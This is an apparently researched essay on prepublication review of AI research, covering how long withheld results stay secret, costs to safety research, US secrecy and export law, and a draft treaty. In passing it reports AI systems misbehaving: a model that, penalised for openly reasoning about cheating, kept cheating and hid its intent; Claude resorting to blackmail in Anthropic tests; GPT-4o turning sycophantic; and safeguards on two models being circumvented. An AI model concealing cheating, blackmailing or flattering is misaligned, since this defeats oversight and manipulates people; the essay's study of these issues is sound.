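| Private benchmarks (forum post) | 8–10 months |

An idea may stay secret for longer than these figures suggest. The lag is measured from a model's release, but the company may have had the idea a year earlier. Raschka notes that laboratories may also have reached the same scores sooner with private models. And a developer can match a score without finding the idea behind it, by using more data, a different method or the closed model's own answers.

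The lag can also be longer than the time a result stays secret. A developer may know exactly how a leading model works and still need six months to get the processors and train its own. A closed competitor may find the idea long before any open-weight developer does, and not disclose it. The lag is a better guide to when a dangerous ability will become available to anyone with the right hardware, which is the more important question for some reviews.

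### A formula for the delay bought

A simple model combines rediscovery with leaks. Let *L* be the rate at which a withheld result leaks, and let *r* be the rate at which each of *n* rival groups finds it. If these events happen independently and at constant rates, the chance that the result is still secret after *t* months is

e^(−Lt) × (e^(−rt))^n = e^(−(L + nr)t)

and the average delay is

1 / (L + nr)

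Suppose, using invented numbers, that a secret result would take 24 months on average to leak, and that each of five rival groups would take 30 months on average to find it. The result would then stay secret for an average of 1/(1/24 + 5/30), or 4.8 months. Stopping every leak would raise this only to 6 months, because a rival would find the result before it leaked 80% of the time. The next table varies the number of rivals.

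| Rivals | Expected delay with leaks | Expected delay without leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Five, averaging 30 months each | 4.8 months | 6 months |
| Two, averaging 30 months each | 9.2 months | 15 months |
| Ten, averaging 30 months each | 2.7 months | 3 months |
| Five, averaging 15 years each | 14.4 months | 36 months |

Better security extends the delay by months when rivals are few or far from the answer, but by very little when many are close to it. A laboratory with a limited security budget should therefore spend it on its most surprising results. Recruiting rivals into the review also helps, because the delay continues if a rival finds the result and withholds it too, although recruiting them adds people who might leak it.

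The most doubtful assumption is that the rate of rediscovery stays constant. Little about differential cryptanalysis appeared in public for 14 years, and then several researchers discovered it within about two years. Public research on cryptography had grown by then, and there were new ciphers to attack, such as FEAL. The rate probably rises as a field publishes the results that an idea builds on, so a long period without rediscovery is weak evidence that the next year will pass without one.

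Rivals are not independent either, because they read the same papers and hire from the same universities. If all five would find the result at the same moment, they count as one group, and the expected delay in the illustration would be 13.3 months instead of 4.8. Real rivals lie somewhere between these extremes, so counting every laboratory as a separate searcher underestimates how long secrecy would delay them.

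Other errors make the formula overestimate the delay. It assumes every rival starts from zero, but one of them may already have the result and be keeping quiet for commercial reasons. This is quite likely in machine learning, where Google DeepMind holds back "strategic" papers for six months. Withholding the result would not delay that rival at all. A public log entry or a rumour would also raise *r*, because rivals search harder once they know there is something to find. Cocks, for example, took half an hour to solve a problem that Ellis had already shown to be solvable.

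A leak may also reach only one rival. The secret then counts as lost in the formula, even though most of the world still lacks the result. A committee worried about small groups with modest budgets might not mind if one more large company had the imaginary method that halves training costs.

### When AI does the searching

All the historical intervals come from periods when people did the research, but AI's role in research appears to be growing quickly. In *TasteVal*, which compares AI models with human experts at choosing experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn found that the models' efficiency with experimental computing has doubled about every three months since December 2025. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in October its agents independently completed 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23%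 in March.

Neither figure means that rivals will find a withheld result twice as fast, because the parts of a project that AI speeds up least limit how much sooner it finishes. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. Suppose each rival takes 30 months on average, half of it spent thinking and coding and half waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the thinking and coding twice as fast, the average falls to 22.5 months and the expected delay in the illustration falls from 4.8 months to about 3.8. Even if thinking and coding took no time, the experiments would take 15 months and the expected delay would be about 2.7 months. AI that chooses better experiments, as in *TasteVal*, would also shorten the waiting.

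AI may also increase the number of groups searching. A small team that could never have hired 20 researchers can now run 20 agents, if it can pay for them. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, so for now the large companies can search far more widely than anyone else.

If a new model produces an idea that people have missed, a rival may get the same idea once it has a model of similar ability. Groups that ask the same model the same question may get the same idea in the same week. The lag between models would then be a much better guide to how long an idea stays secret. Most current estimates of that lag are between three and seven months. A company can train its own models to refuse some requests, as Anthropic and OpenAI are doing for attacks on encryption, but it can't do the same for an open-weight model that someone else has released.

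Automation could instead lengthen the delay if the leading laboratory keeps its best research model private, because its agents might then produce discoveries faster than rivals could repeat them. Goldwasser's warning that adversaries will make similar discoveries anyway would still be correct, but those discoveries might take a year instead of a few months. The public evidence does not yet settle which effect is stronger, but it does make the 16-year delay for differential cryptanalysis a poor precedent for an idea that a machine found in a few hours.

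### When a few months are enough

A short delay is useful when defenders have a specific task that they can finish in time. In the simple model, the chance that a result stays secret throughout a task of *T* months is e^(−T/D), where *D* is the expected delay in months, so halving the length of the task helps as much as doubling the expected delay. If *D* is 4.8 months, the chance is 66% for a task of two months, 29% for six months and 8% for a year.

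The move to post-quantum encryption is the clearest current example. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching by mid-2027, with critical systems done earlier. American and British authorities aim to complete the upgrade by the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). An organisation that keeps to the 2031 schedule would need the secret to last about four years.

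Some protective tasks, such as shipping a software update, take only days or weeks. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them. Keeping a fix private until the update ships would protect users even if it could not have stayed secret for another month.

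According to The Decoder, AISI warns that defenders have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack because the lag of open-weight models is shrinking. For the halving method, nobody has a patch to install or a system to replace, so a committee that wanted to hold it back for five months would have to name another task and find someone able to finish it in that time. The task might be building a test for a dangerous ability that many more groups could soon afford to train.

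## What review would cost safety research

Delaying publication is meant to allow time for work that safety researchers would mostly do, but they rely on published capability research to do it. Some of their results also make models more capable, so review would cover part of their work too.

### Training from human feedback

The best-known overlap between safety and capability research is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI's alignment team applied it to GPT-3.

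1. Contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a second model to predict their rankings.
3. The team trained the first model to give answers that the second one scored highly.

The resulting model, InstructGPT, made things up 21% of the time on tasks where the answer should have come only from the supplied text, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It was also far more useful. Contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A reviewer could not have released the reduction in fabrication and withheld the gain in usefulness, because the same training method produced both. OpenAI then used that method for ChatGPT, which drew a great deal of money into AI.

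Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, defends the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argues that researchers need a working basic method before they can study harder problems, such as models that mislead the people judging them, and that others were increasingly likely to develop RLHF anyway. His "wild" guess was that his work from 2017 to 2020 on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

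Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the post appeared, disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had brought in about $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano gave more credit to the easy chat interface. He accepted that $10 billion might be 2–5% of total AI investment, and estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. Habryka expected each of these extra dollars to speed up AI development three to five times as much as the average dollar spent on AI.

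Even with hindsight, the two men disagreed about how much RLHF had mattered. A reviewer of the first RLHF paper in 2017 would have had to predict its effects from experiments with simulated robots and Atari games.

### Interpretability and new architectures

Interpretability researchers examine the inside of a model to explain what it does. In 2022 a team at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier appearance of the current token and copy the token that followed it. These heads seem to account for much of a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt.

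In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used this finding to improve state space models, a rival to the transformer. These models need less computation than transformers to handle long texts, but they were worse at predicting language. To find out why, the team gave small models two tasks based on research on induction heads. In one, the model had to recall which token had followed a special marker earlier in a sequence. A model with a transformer's attention mechanism scored 100%, while models with two existing state space designs scored 35.6% and 6.8%.

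The team then designed a layer called H3 that could do both tasks and also predicted ordinary text better than the older designs. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 21.0, compared with 24.0 for the better of those designs and 20.6 for a transformer of the same size. A hybrid of H3 and attention scored 19.6, better than the transformer.

The forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* reports that the developers of Hyena, a later architecture, also thanked interpretability researchers for inspiration, but it describes both designs as unlikely to speed up AI much. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) wrote that they knew of only two capability papers for which interpretability had been a core motivation. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, believes one could make a very long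 list of examples, and adds a discovery about "register tokens" that improved image models.

Holding back the interpretability papers with the largest capability gains could mean holding back those that help safety most. Hobbhahn and Chan expect the two benefits to grow together, since a tool that explains more about a model is more useful for both purposes. A strict reviewer might still conclude that interpretability papers improve capabilities now but offer only a hope of safety later. Potts, an enthusiast for the field, could not name a clear case in which interpretability had made AI safer. When GPT-4o became extremely flattering in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing its training and instructions.

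### How closely safety scores track capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the overlap. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, based on the main pattern in its results across a dozen standard tests. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on that score and their ranking on various safety benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

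| What the benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Recognising what is ethical (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Not flattering the user | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they studied largely tracked capability, so a company could raise its "safety" scores simply by training a bigger model. They also found it hard to predict which benchmarks would track capability.

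Their models are now old, and later results are more mixed. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on benchmarks for AI agents. One of these, R-Judge, asks a model to spot unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did. Its correlation with general knowledge was 0.71 when the score weighted unsafe and harmless records equally, but only 0.16 when the score counted just the harmless ones. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) concludes that capability and safety gains in agents are only partly correlated, and that safety training reduced agents' weaknesses more than growth in capability would predict.

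These correlations show whether more capable models do better on safety tests, but a reviewer needs to know whether publishing a safety method will make other people's models more capable. Publishing RLHF clearly did, whereas publishing a method for removing knowledge of pathogens probably would not.

### Five costs

Review would hinder safety research even if it never withheld a safety paper. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by the news site Transformer, reports that safety research increasingly happens inside AI companies. Outsiders can question a finished model, but they often need to train small versions with and without a particular step to find out why it misbehaves. If a review had withheld DeepSeek's method for training reasoning models, the Berkeley team could not have reproduced it so quickly and cheaply. Only company staff could have run these training experiments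 on the newest methods, and outsiders might have spent a year studying a kind of model that nobody was building any more.

The other four costs depend on how many safety papers the review holds back. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum post, collects accounts from current and former staff at the leading companies about how much safety work already goes unpublished. Calvin French-Owen, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote that most of its safety work is not published. Leo Gao, who still worked there, said that most of its research on extinction-level risks is. Two Anthropic researchers said the company leans towards publishing, but that writing papers takes time. The sample is small and informal, and the post attributes most of the unpublished work to harmless causes such as lack of time.

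Unpublished results go unchecked, and safety results often need checking. R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a model that answers "unsafe" every time scores

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so this useless strategy scores 0.69. Wang and colleagues found that it beat five of 21 models, all of which could tell safe from unsafe to some degree. They could show this because the benchmark's records and scoring code are public. They also saw an apparent trade-off between two kinds of safety when they tested seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but it vanished when they tested 18. A company with a private benchmark and only seven models might have believed in the trade-off for years.

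Secrecy also makes laboratories repeat each other's work. The forum post cites interviews in the self-driving car industry, where companies treat safety data as a competitive advantage. One interviewee described cars from many firms driving around the San Francisco Bay Area to "collect the same data over and over." Some repetition is useful because a second team may catch the first team's mistake, but only if the teams compare results.

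Delayed warnings are probably the most serious harm review would do to safety research. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that when it penalised a model for thinking openly about cheating, the model often went on cheating and hid its intentions. Other developers needed to know this before they trained their own models the same way. A six-month review would have delayed the warning until September. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models safety knowledge as reducing every later danger, so the earlier it is gained, the more dangers it reduces. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a related model and assumes that at full speed AI would take 18 months to pass through its most dangerous period of growth, so a six-month review would last a third of that period.

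Review would also hurt junior researchers' job prospects. Hobbhahn and Chan call publishing the most obvious way for a newcomer to get noticed by an organisation. Training programmes in AI safety often last only a few months, so a long review could outlast the programme and leave a participant applying for jobs without a published paper. Delays would do less harm to established researchers, whose colleagues already know what they can do. Hobbhahn and Chan also advise beginners not to worry much about danger, since a first project is very unlikely to do great harm. Reviewers could therefore clear most beginners' papers quickly.

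### Unwelcome findings

Reviewers with the power to block dangerous papers can also use it to block embarrassing ones. In 2020 Google began reviewing its researchers' work on "sensitive topics". That December, Reuters reported that staff had to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before studying subjects such as face analysis, and that on at least three occasions managers had asked authors not to cast Google's technology in a negative light.

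In December 2020, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI, left the company in a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models. Google had asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Google said she had resigned, and Gebru said Google had fired her. The paper came out in 2021 and has thousands of citations.

More recent disputes are similar. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, says in *On closed-door AI safety research* that he met resistance on several projects when he wanted to publish work that drew attention to extreme risks. Gao did not feel such pressure but warned that colleagues might. A former OpenAI policy researcher found it much harder to publish work that described a problem without offering a solution. In December 2025 *Wired* reported that an economist had left OpenAI because he thought it had become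 reluctant to publish unfavourable findings about AI's effect on the economy. The 2026 dispute over how much control Anthropic and OpenAI should have over outside evaluators' reports raises the same concern. Most of these accounts come from people who had fallen out with a company or were negotiating with one, but the accounts cover several companies over six years.

Companies have an understandable reason to hesitate before publishing unflattering safety results. After Anthropic published tests in which Claude resorted to blackmail, many news articles attacked Claude, and one forum commenter complained that the press was punishing the only company open enough to report such results.

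A danger review would make it easier to defend suppressing embarrassing findings. Details of a working jailbreak are embarrassing to the developer and useful to criminals, so an outsider who knew only that reviewers had withheld a paper containing them could not tell why. The risk of such suppression is greatest if the developer reviews its own staff's papers. A government reviewer would have less reason to protect a product, but might want to suppress findings about systems the government uses.

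### Safety researchers who chose secrecy

Some safety researchers have nevertheless decided that their own work was too risky to publish. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, announced that it would keep most new results internal unless it had a specific reason to release them. Its researchers hoped to understand the foundations of intelligent systems well enough to make them safe, and feared that others could use the same understanding to build more powerful ones. MIRI also wanted its staff to pursue ideas without first asking whether each one was safe to share, and to spend less time explaining unfinished work.

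In late 2020 Nate Soares, who led MIRI, wrote that the research programme had largely failed and that he and co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. MIRI later turned mostly to public communication and policy. Secrecy may have had little to do with the failure, because the problem is very hard and researchers who publish their work haven't solved it either. But since most of the work is still private, other researchers cannot learn much from what MIRI tried.

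Conjecture, a London company, published a policy in 2022 that sorted its projects into secret, private and public, with secret projects open only to named people. It wanted to avoid speeding up capability research and hoped other laboratories would adopt similar rules. Its co-founder Connor Leahy had earlier held back his copy of GPT-2. Conjecture changed its research direction in 2023, and Leahy has since campaigned for legal limits on powerful AI, so the company's experience provides little evidence of how well such a policy works over time.

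The best argument for Hobbhahn and Chan's caution is that a few findings may matter enormously. One researcher they consulted thinks that proper alignment would require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand, and that anyone who understood them that well could probably make them far more powerful. If so, it is little reassurance that small papers have done no harm so far. Hobbhahn and Chan suggest sharing the riskiest work with a small trusted circle first and publishing the rest widely. Neel, another researcher they consulted, agrees that authors should consider the danger but worries more about paralysis. He would rather researchers chose projects that are clearly worth publishing.

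### Would slower capability work buy safety research more time?

Supporters of review can argue that safety research would gain more from a slowdown than it would lose from reduced openness. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if capabilities advance twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety work before the next one replaces it. Racing also draws people away from safety. In the model from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a company at full speed uses half its computing power for capability research and 5% for safety, and the safety work continues during a pause.

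Review before publication is much weaker than a pause, because a company can go on using a method that it may not publish. It slows only those who would have learned from the paper. It may also slow safety research, which a pause in that model does not. Suppose review lengthens the time between generations of AI by a fraction *g* and slows safety research by a fraction *s*. Safety researchers then get more done per generation only if

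(1 + g)(1 − s) > 1

If review stretches a ten-month generation to eleven months, *g* is 0.1, and more safety research gets done per generation only if review slows that research by less than about 9%. A 5% slowdown would mean about 4.5% more safety research per generation, and a 15% slowdown would mean 6.5% less. Nobody has measured *g* or the slowdown, but a review that held safety papers for as long as capability papers could easily reduce the amount of safety research done per generation.

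Christiano's objection is that holding back methods that make AI useful leads people to underestimate it, so progress may be slower now but more abrupt later. He also expects most of the effective safety work to happen when systems are close to being dangerous. That was a good reason not to worry much about a few days lost in 2018. Models are far more capable in 2026, so by the same reasoning a month gained now is worth more than one gained then.

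### Exempting safety research

A review system could exempt safety papers, but someone would have to decide which papers qualify. If a field had 1,000 safety papers and 9,000 capability papers, a panel that misclassified 10% of each kind would exempt 900 of each. Half of the exemptions would be mistakes, even if every author were honest.

If safety research were exempt from review, many authors would label their capability work as safety research to avoid it. Ren and colleagues report that capability work already gets this label when it comes from a safety team or a famous safety researcher, when a company wants good publicity, or when an applicant wants a grant. *On closed-door AI safety research* warns of the reverse problem, that companies might relabel safety research as capability research if the law forced them to publish safety research.

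Reviewers could exempt papers whose measured correlation with capability is low, a test that might be harder to game than a label. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes this rule for a fund, which would pay only for safety projects whose correlation, measured as Ren and colleagues do, stays below a threshold. But authors would soon learn to choose a convenient metric. Ren and colleagues tested two common measures of calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and found that one had a correlation with accuracy of 0.96 and the other 0.20. Small samples also make the correlations less reliable. When Wang and colleagues drew seven models at random from their 18, a quarter of the draws showed a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, between two benchmarks that were unrelated in the full set. The research on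 induction heads would have had no score, because Ren and colleagues left out interpretability for lack of established benchmarks.

Some safety papers deserve a check even if they add nothing to capability. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that techniques for making AI obey its operators also help operators with bad intentions, and recommends that alignment papers include a short assessment of this risk. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) raises a similar concern but opposes stopping the research, because poorly aligned models already hurt people.

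A narrower exemption could cover particular kinds of results instead of everything labelled as safety research. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), which came out of a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, identifies safety work that competitors would gain from sharing, including certain verification methods, risk management standards, risk evaluations, and the thresholds at which a risk becomes unacceptable. It compares such sharing to the way Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety while competing for customers. A rival could learn little from most of this work about how to build a better model, and a reviewer could recognise it without predicting its effect on the whole field.

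Papers on RLHF and induction heads would fall outside such an exemption, so reviewers would still have to decide the hardest cases. Evaluations also need care because, as Hobbhahn and Chan warn, developers may train their models to pass any test that becomes public. A laboratory could address this by publishing its method and results immediately while keeping some of the questions secret.

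## Who could require review, and how it could be enforced

Authors who disagree with a reviewer can post their paper anyway, unless they would lose a job, a grant or a place at a conference, or go to prison, for doing so. Different bodies control these penalties, and none has power over every author.

| Who requires review | What it controls | Papers it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Employers | Contracts, pay, access to computing power | Work from universities, independent researchers and companies without a review |
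| Funders | Grants and their conditions | Research that companies pay for themselves, including most work on the largest models |
| Conferences and arXiv | Acceptance and prestige | Blog posts, code releases and papers on personal websites |
| A government | Fines, prison, export licences | Papers by authors in other countries |
| States acting together | Each member's laws, plus inspections and sanctions | Work in non-member countries, and secret work |

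Employers have the strongest legal basis for requiring review. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had promised in his contract to submit anything he wrote about the agency for review, then published a book on the fall of Saigon without doing so. In 1980 the US Supreme Court let the government take his earnings from the book, even though the government did not argue that it revealed classified information. The security clearances that the NSA was reportedly considering for cryptographers at AI companies would presumably require a similar promise.

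Funders have a weaker legal basis for requiring review. In 1991 a federal judge struck down a clause in a government contract that would have let officials stop Stanford University from publishing preliminary results on an artificial heart device. Funders more commonly restrict whom researchers work with. The Association of American Universities notes that the Defense Department may not fund universities that do fundamental research with certain listed foreign organisations.

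Conferences and arXiv could require review soonest, because they can already refuse papers on their own authority. But refusal would hurt a student who needs publications far more than a company that can publish on its own blog, and the company is more likely to have a dangerous result.

### Secrecy statutes

The strictest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made all data on the manufacture of atomic weapons secret unless a government commission decided that publication was safe. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never seen a government file. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) cite the act as a precedent for restricting AI research in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The act does not cover AI training methods,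 so Congress would have to pass a new law. The government would also start with less control over the knowledge than it had in 1946, when most people who knew how to build a bomb had worked for it, because knowledge of how to train AI is spread across private companies and universities.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers any technology, but only in patent applications. According to Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*, the Patent Office screens every application and sends sensitive ones to a defence agency. If the agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the office must order secrecy for up to a year, and the agency can have the order renewed every year without limit.

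Under the U.S. Code, owners can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. They can also claim compensation, but they have to prove they lost sales, which is difficult when they were forbidden to show anyone the invention. The maximum penalty for disclosure is still a $10,000 fine and two years in prison, the same penalty George Davida faced in 1978.

The government uses this power more often than it did a few years ago. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* gives the Patent Office's figures:

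| Fiscal year | Orders in effect at year's end | New orders | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 |

The Navy and Air Force asked for 281 of the 356 new secrecy orders in 2024, and the NSA asked for two. Orders on private inventors are the most legally doubtful. The Federation of American Scientists calls them constitutionally suspect because they stop private citizens from speaking.

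The act would rarely apply to a paper like the hypothetical one on halving training costs. Authors who want to give a method away don't need to patent it, and American law lets those who want a patent publish first and apply within a year.

### Export controls and the exemption for open research

US export law applies to knowledge as well as goods, so explaining a controlled technology to a foreign colleague in California counts as exporting it. Most academic work is exempt because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* excludes fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish.

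The exemption creates an odd problem for prepublication review. Researchers keep it only while they are free to publish, and the rule lists the checks that do not count against them:

- a short delay to protect patent rights
- a sponsor's check that the paper does not reveal the sponsor's own confidential information
- a federal laboratory's system for clearing its scientists' work

The list doesn't include a check for danger by an independent board. If authors accept a board's power to block their paper, the work loses the exemption until the restriction ends. Under a separate note, research that authors voluntarily submit to the US government for review qualifies for the exemption once they release it in line with the outcome.

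So a university that joined an independent review might need a licence to discuss an unpublished method with a foreign student while the paper was under review. This would often make no difference, because much technology needs no licence for most countries. But institutions are careful to keep the exemption. Berkeley Lab, a federal research laboratory, tells its staff that the exemption applies only if neither a sponsor nor the government has to approve publication. The bureau could remove the obstacle by adding reviews for danger to its list.

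The exemption's definition of fundamental research closely follows NSDD-189, a directive President Reagan signed in 1985. The directive, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), says that such research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the funding agency must classify the work, and it should decide whether to do so before awarding the grant. A National Academy of Sciences study had found that universities and open scientific communication played only a minor part in the transfer of American technology to the Soviet Union.

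NSDD-189 would not prevent review at an AI company, because it covers only federally funded work and treats proprietary research separately. Statutes override it, and a later president could replace it. Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026) reports that a White House strategy of August 2026 calls for "novel security solutions" to protect American research, so the 1985 directive may come under pressure to change.

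### Three court cases on prior restraint

A law that required authors to get permission before publishing would be a prior restraint, which American courts presume unconstitutional. Three cases came close to settling whether the government can impose one on technical information.

In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, and in March a federal judge, Robert Warren, temporarily forbade publication. He reasoned that wrongly delaying the article would be less harmful than wrongly allowing it, which could contribute to nuclear war.

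The injunction had kept the article out of print for about six months when, that September, a newspaper printed a letter by another amateur, Charles Hansen, containing much of the same information. The letter made the injunction pointless. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November. Scher and colleagues point out that this left open whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional.

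The other two cases concerned encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had devised, as a paper and as source code. The State Department told him in 1993 that he needed an arms-export licence for both. After he sued, it dropped the requirement for the paper but kept it for the code. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one, holding that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and provided no proper review by a court. The court then withdrew that opinion so that a larger panel of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the panel could decide, so the ruling is not binding precedent.

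Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law. Officials let him export a printed book chapter that contained code but required a licence to export the same kind of material electronically. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court sent his case back to a lower court without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

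A paper in English and equations has an even stronger claim to protection than code. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government could stop publication only if disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the nation. The government almost certainly couldn't meet that test for the halving method, because any harm from it would be indirect, but it might for a working attack on RSA.

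Procedure would matter too. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and get a prompt ruling from a judge. Leonard Adleman's 1980 grant limited government review to sixty days, which met the requirement for a quick decision better than the rules Bernstein challenged.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights are speech but recommends including First Amendment protections in any system that licenses them. A system for reviewing papers would need those protections even more. A court would probably strike down a general licence requirement for AI research, but it might uphold an order against publishing a single paper that poses a specific, near-term danger.

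### Europe, Britain and China

European export rules also exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, although the Dutch government still demanded a licence for Ron Fouchier's bird flu paper. In Britain, the Export Control Act 2002 protects ordinary scientific communication unless the government can show that a restriction is necessary. Both could allow a government to stop a particular paper, but neither sets up routine review. The EU's AI Act regulates models and systems, and exempts those built solely for scientific research.

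China has fewer legal obstacles to requiring review. Its list of technologies that need permission for export has included some AI methods since 2020. In April that year, CNN reported that Chinese universities had told researchers to get approval from central government officials before submitting papers on the origin of COVID-19. This was a working system of prepublication review, and it shows how easily such a system can be used to protect a government from embarrassment. Yet Chinese companies have kept publishing detailed training recipes, so the government has either not wanted to stop them or seen an advantage in letting them continue.

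### What American AI rules cover in 2026

The main American AI rules regulate models and the companies that train them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Both laws mostly require companies to disclose more, and neither requires anyone to submit a research paper for approval.

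Federal testing has the same limit. The 2 June executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directed agencies to design a voluntary system in which developers could give the government up to 30 days with a powerful model before sharing it with other partners. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, based on their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order does not mention papers, and it specifies that nothing in the section on this system authorises compulsory licensing or "preclearance" of new models.

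Officials presented the resulting framework to leading companies in August but did not publish it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework appears to leave out open-weight models and that companies must limit their own staff's access to a model during the review. Critics said the framework was in effect a licensing system. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered.

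The government has also shown that it can act without anyone's consent. According to Masnick, in *export controls*, it imposed export controls in June on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after someone found a way around their safeguards, and the company shut off access to both. A later version, Fable 5.2, is publicly available. In November the government added controls on remote access to advanced chips and on the design and manufacture of advanced semiconductors, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

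The US government can quickly stop the sale of a model and can limit who rents the processors to train one, but the exemption for published research still covers a researcher who posts the training method.

### A draft treaty that restricts research

The most detailed proposal to restrict AI research by treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that once kept its own results secret. Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement, led by the United States and China, to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks). It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24.

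Limits on computation weaken as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10^22 operations would achieve what a run of 10^24 achieves today after

log 100 / log 3 ≈ 4.2 years

Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that greatly increase general ability or dramatically reduce the computation it takes
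- methods for training outside monitored facilities or evading the limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- better designs for AI chips

An international body would sort this research into two groups, controlled and prohibited. Member states would monitor controlled research and make it available for inspection. Nobody could carry out prohibited research, or fund, host, teach or publish it. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general ability. The halving method might fall in either group or neither, depending on whether the body thought a twofold saving was dramatic.

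The draft goes much further than prepublication review. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but see no other way to keep the limits on computation effective. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, that inspections could leak secrets, and that some of the agreement's powers could help authoritarian rulers.

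### How each proposal would catch evasion

Breaking a publication rule is easy to detect because the paper is public, while breaking a ban on research is much harder to detect. Punishing a named author may deter others, but readers will already have seen the method. An anonymous author may escape punishment altogether.

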